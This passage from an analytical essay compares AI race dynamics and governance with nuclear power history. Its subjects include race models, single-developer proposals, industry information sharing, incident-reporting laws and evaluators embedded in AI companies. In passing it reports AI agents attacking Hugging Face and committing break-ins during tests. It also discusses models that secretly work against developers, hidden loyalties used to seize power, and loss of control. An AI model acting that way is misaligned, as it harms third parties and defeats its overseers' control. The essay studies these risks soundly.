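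They also found that teams take more risks when they know more about capabilities, which seems to count against openness between companies. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager trace this result to two assumptions they consider unrealistic, that the most capable team always wins and that only the winner can cause a disaster. In their own model, teams took no risks when luck played a large part, regardless of what they knew. As capability mattered more, secrecy was at first more dangerous than openness, and openness became more dangerous only when capability almost decided the race. The overall risk rose when losing teams could also cause disasters, because each team then gained less from its own caution. They note that leading AI companies publish results about their capabilities and still invest in safety. They also warn against relying heavily on any one model, including theirs.

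A more recent model gives the number of companies a larger role. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much risk a month of delay must remove before a company will accept it:

hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of companies and r is the monthly cost of waiting for profits. κ measures how much a head start improves a company's odds of becoming the market leader, and π is the value of leadership as a share of everything the companies stand to gain. The first term grows with N because each company counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates. The second term is the gain from taking the lead from another company.

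The table shows Gan's results for the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. The hurdle in the first row is the value when N is 1, which is the same as under a rule that sets one pace for everyone.

| Companies | Hurdle (% per month) | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
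|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, or several under a common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Two | 5.0 | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four | 10.6 | 95% | 15 | 81% |

The 18 months and 75 percent for three companies are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they illustrate a mechanism and are not predictions. If the risk for three companies is 25 percent, a common rule still lowers it to about 4 percent. In this model, a rule that binds every company works as well as having only one company, so the result supports regulating speed as much as merging.

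Gan also holds each company's computing power fixed, so going from three companies to two removes a third of the industry's chips. In a real merger, the remaining companies would keep those chips. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead hold the industry's total resources fixed. They too find that firms put more into speed and less into safety as the number of firms grows. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect to be worse off if anyone reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide range of mental work. A catastrophe would hit them even if they dropped out, so they prefer to stay in and hope to win. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda favors both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain,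 so that they can afford both safety and progress.

These models differ on how much one company can achieve alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down if one company convincingly commits to caution. In Gan's model, if one of three companies slows to the pace the common rule would set, the other two reduce the share of their computing power used for capability only from 50 to 35 percent. This lowers the risk to 57 percent, which achieves about a quarter of the improvement the rule would bring.

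Companies might also restrain one another without merging. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety knowledge advances steadily. If the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome of the simple strategies the paper examines. If the danger is high, the firms pause until safety catches up, and at intermediate levels either can happen. Restraint is harder when a firm can hide its internal models, because it can build a lead before its rival reacts. Openness therefore helps in this model, but it hurt in the 2013 model, where teams chose their safety level once and could not respond to each other.

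There is little direct evidence about how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired several hundred volunteers in a game. Each round, a player could advance one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely, and the unsafe choice raised that player's own chance of a setback at the end. The researchers had expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent instead of 60, but found no difference. A later, exploratory analysis found that players took more risks after their opponent had taken them, and tended to take more when they were behind. All the races had two players, so the experiment does not show whether five competitors race harder than two.

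Nuclear history offers almost no evidence on this point, because reactor owners were not racing each other to a decisive invention. But a company can hurry without a rival, as EDF did with the N4 reactors and Flamanville 3.

### Proposals for one developer

Some proposals would leave a single developer. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose an international institution that alone could develop advanced AI. Its member states would impose a global moratorium on all other advanced development, share the benefits and leave companies free to build narrow AI for particular tasks. The paper does not address whether governments would agree to this or how they would enforce it.

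*Taking control* (2023) combines the same institution with a worldwide cap on computing power. Nobody outside the institution could train a comparable model, so its researchers could study dangerous systems without a competitor close behind. They would work in closed facilities on an isolated network, under strict security. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, includes a draft treaty for a joint project in *An international project to develop AGI*. A Forethought podcast discusses a version modeled on Intelsat, the international satellite organization, which would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure under a coalition led by the United States.

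A license could restrict entry less drastically. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson suggest that several projects could continue if each needed a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Jasper's idea of screening out utilities incapable of running a reactor was similar. But American reactor licenses did not keep the number of owners small, and about fifty utilities obtained them. A license reduces the number of developers only if some of them cannot meet its standard, or if the government limits how many it issues.

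The nuclear findings partly support these proposals. EDF could order a repair across its fleet with one decision, and French officials had to oversee only one company, while the NRC oversaw dozens. But a frontier AI regulator would oversee perhaps five large companies, each of which can already change its model for every customer at once. The difficulty of overseeing fifty utilities is therefore a weak argument for going from five developers to one.

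Pooled safety research might help more. Models from different developers make many of the same errors, so a method that fixes one company's model could often help the others. A single project would spread these methods automatically, though companies could also publish them. Experience building reactors gives little guidance here, because AI developers rarely repeat a design.

Hadshar and Davidson also describe a compromise in which a central project trains the basic model and tests its safety, then lets many companies adapt the model and sell access to it. West Germany had a similar arrangement, in which many utilities ran reactors from a single designer and ran them well. But every company would inherit the basic model's faults, just as the P'4 reactors shared their pipe layout.

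### Power, independent checks and a single point of failure

Hadshar and Davidson think merging the Western projects would probably do more harm than good, though they are very uncertain. They agree that a merger would reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps by less than expected. Teams inside one project could still compete, and regulation could slow separate companies without a merger. Competition also sometimes rewards safety, since rivals have reason to examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and sell safer products when customers can tell the difference.

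The effect on a race with China is harder to predict. Combining the West's chips would speed up its project and could widen its lead, leaving more time to pause later. But China might respond by combining its own efforts. A government that had justified the project by the need to beat China might also find it politically difficult to stop at the critical moment. France's reactor program had no domestic rival either, but it had a national purpose and a timetable, and France kept building reactors after demand forecasts had collapsed.

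Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the reasons for a national race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) are also reasons to avoid one. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states put their survival first, a rival that expected to lose permanently would have good reason to attack the other's project early. Katzke and Futerman also expect a race to increase the risk of losing control of superintelligence and to undermine liberal democracy, even if the country that started it won. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and races mainly because it doubts the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each would gain by racing whatever the other did. If this description is right, states can reach an agreement by finding ways to reassure each other.

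A merger between Western companies would not end the competition. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. It also warns that racing encourages secrecy and that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. Merging the companies most worried about safety would not restrain that developer unless a ban or a license also covered it.

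Hadshar and Davidson object to a merger mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project would work closely with the government, have less reason to sell its best systems, and leave fewer outside experts able to expose wrongdoing. Someone could more easily build a hidden loyalty into its models and use them to seize power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI would in effect become a world government if AI then improved quickly enough. EDF's history doesn't help us judge this danger because, although EDF produced most of France's electricity, it could not use its reactors to overrule the state that owned it.

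A single project would also be easier to guard against theft but more attractive to thieves. The strongest objection from the French record is that it would be a single point of failure. When a shared fault threatened many of EDF's reactors, the regulator had to consider the electricity supply before closing them. A government that relied on one AI model for defense or administration might likewise hesitate to withdraw it. A regulator of a single AI project could also come to depend on its developer's knowledge, as French officials once depended on EDF and the CEA.

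Several developers can also find faults in each other's work. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Anthropic found worrying behavior in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially when users asked for help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models were good at following the proper order of instructions but weaker against attempts to get around their safeguards. A year later, OpenAI's disclosure of a separate breach prompted the review in which Anthropic discovered the break-ins during Irregular's tests. A single developer would not have had another company's disclosure to prompt that review.

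The weight people give these arguments depends heavily on how dangerous they think AI is. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals below 10 percent, compared with 75 percent in Gan's main scenario. Someone who believed the higher figure could reasonably accept a good deal of concentrated power to avoid a race.

### Sharing lessons without merging

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) uses aviation and nuclear power to examine whether competing AI companies could cooperate on safety. It draws an encouraging lesson from both industries, that voluntary bodies can apply companies' expertise and money to emerging risks. It then applies this lesson to two AI groups, including the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023.

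The Forum announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. They share it privately, so outsiders cannot easily judge how well this works. Every major American developer except Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, belongs to the Forum, according to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. But membership is voluntary, and the Forum has no legal authority or government supervisor. The article proposes a model from finance, in which an industry body such as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority writes binding rules that the government can approve or change.

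The Forum also appears to lack INPO's ways of persuading members, such as plant ratings that affect insurance premiums. American law requires reactor owners to help pay for an accident at any other company's plant once that plant's own insurance runs out. The fall in unplanned outages after 1979 supports copying INPO, though nobody has separated INPO's effect from that of stricter NRC rules. INPO did not prevent the hole in the vessel head at Davis-Besse, where the operator failed to act on a lesson that everyone had already received.

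Voluntary membership is also easier to maintain in an established industry. Utilities joined INPO quickly, but several reactor startups have been reluctant to join, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). In July 2026, TerraPower became the first advanced-reactor developer to join (*TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, Nuclear News, 2026). AI has many more startups than nuclear power.

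Commercial rivalry is a more serious obstacle. Most American utilities had their own territories when they founded INPO, so they had little to lose by sharing lessons. Lessons spread poorly between nuclear companies that did compete, such as EDF and Areva, and few from the Finnish EPR reached Flamanville. AI developers compete directly, and a description of how a model failed may reveal how its developer built it. Gan notes that regular meetings between rivals to agree on standards may also raise antitrust concerns.

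Earlier promises to share information had modest results. In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would share information about harms and risks, among other things. A year later, MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024) found more attempts by the companies to break their own models and more watermarking of AI output, but no meaningful transparency or accountability. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University doubted that anyone could tell what the companies would have done anyway, and researchers face the same difficulty in judging INPO's effect.

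**Incident-reporting laws.** California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission. Neither law requires a developer to warn its competitors.

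Nuclear experience supports mandatory reporting but suggests that these laws cover too little. California's definition of a reportable incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, along with models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. The break-ins during Irregular's tests hurt nobody, so they might not have qualified. The 1977 event at Davis-Besse, which could have warned the operators of Three Mile Island, also hurt nobody. France's 1984 order was broader, covering equipment failures and mistakes. Reporting also requires people who can understand the reports, and Three Mile Island's utility lacked them.

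### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Anthropic's pledge to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. At the end of September, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence committed six AI and chip companies to internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. It also doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so in Gan's model it would not slow the race.

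OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names the four organizations that will do the assessments. The table lists their tasks, as ITPro describes them, and the restrictions that Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) found in the announcements.

| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months inside the company; OpenAI chooses which staff it may speak to and can withhold information on technical, security or intellectual property grounds |
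| METR | Assess alignment (whether models do as their developers intend) and monitoring, mainly in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR proposed in October |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves |
| Goodfire | Analyze models during training | "Deep access", without further detail |

Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, concludes that the assessments are not truly independent. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the program as much more restrictive than Altman promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and thinks the arrangement may satisfy the accord, but not the September pledge. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may widen access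 later.

Evaluators inside a company also need its employees to speak freely. The NRC learned of serious problems at Zimmer and Millstone because people came forward. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, their colleagues may become more cautious.

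The nuclear industry has long had inspectors on site, but their presence has not always been enough to catch serious problems. The NRC keeps resident inspectors at every American plant, with a legal right to go where they need to, yet they missed the acid eating through the vessel head at Davis-Besse. EDF's staff at Creusot Forge likewise missed the false records. AI evaluators are in a weaker position than the NRC's inspectors because their access depends on a contract.

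Learning from an accident also takes time. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two METR researchers and a colleague from another nonprofit spent a total of six days investigating at the company, Mother Jones reports. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or overconfident. The Kemeny Commission had about six months to investigate Three Mile Island.

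Nuclear experience also cannot show whether today's AI safety tests are good enough. A reactor inspector can measure a crack and calculate whether the pipe will hold. With AI, it is very difficult to ensure that test results mean much outside the situations researchers tried, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Anka Reuel of Stanford University said that tests become less accurate as they move from single models to systems of many agents.

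An evaluator that works for several developers could pass lessons between them, as INPO's visiting teams do between utilities. Its contracts will determine whether it can warn one company about a weakness it finds at another.
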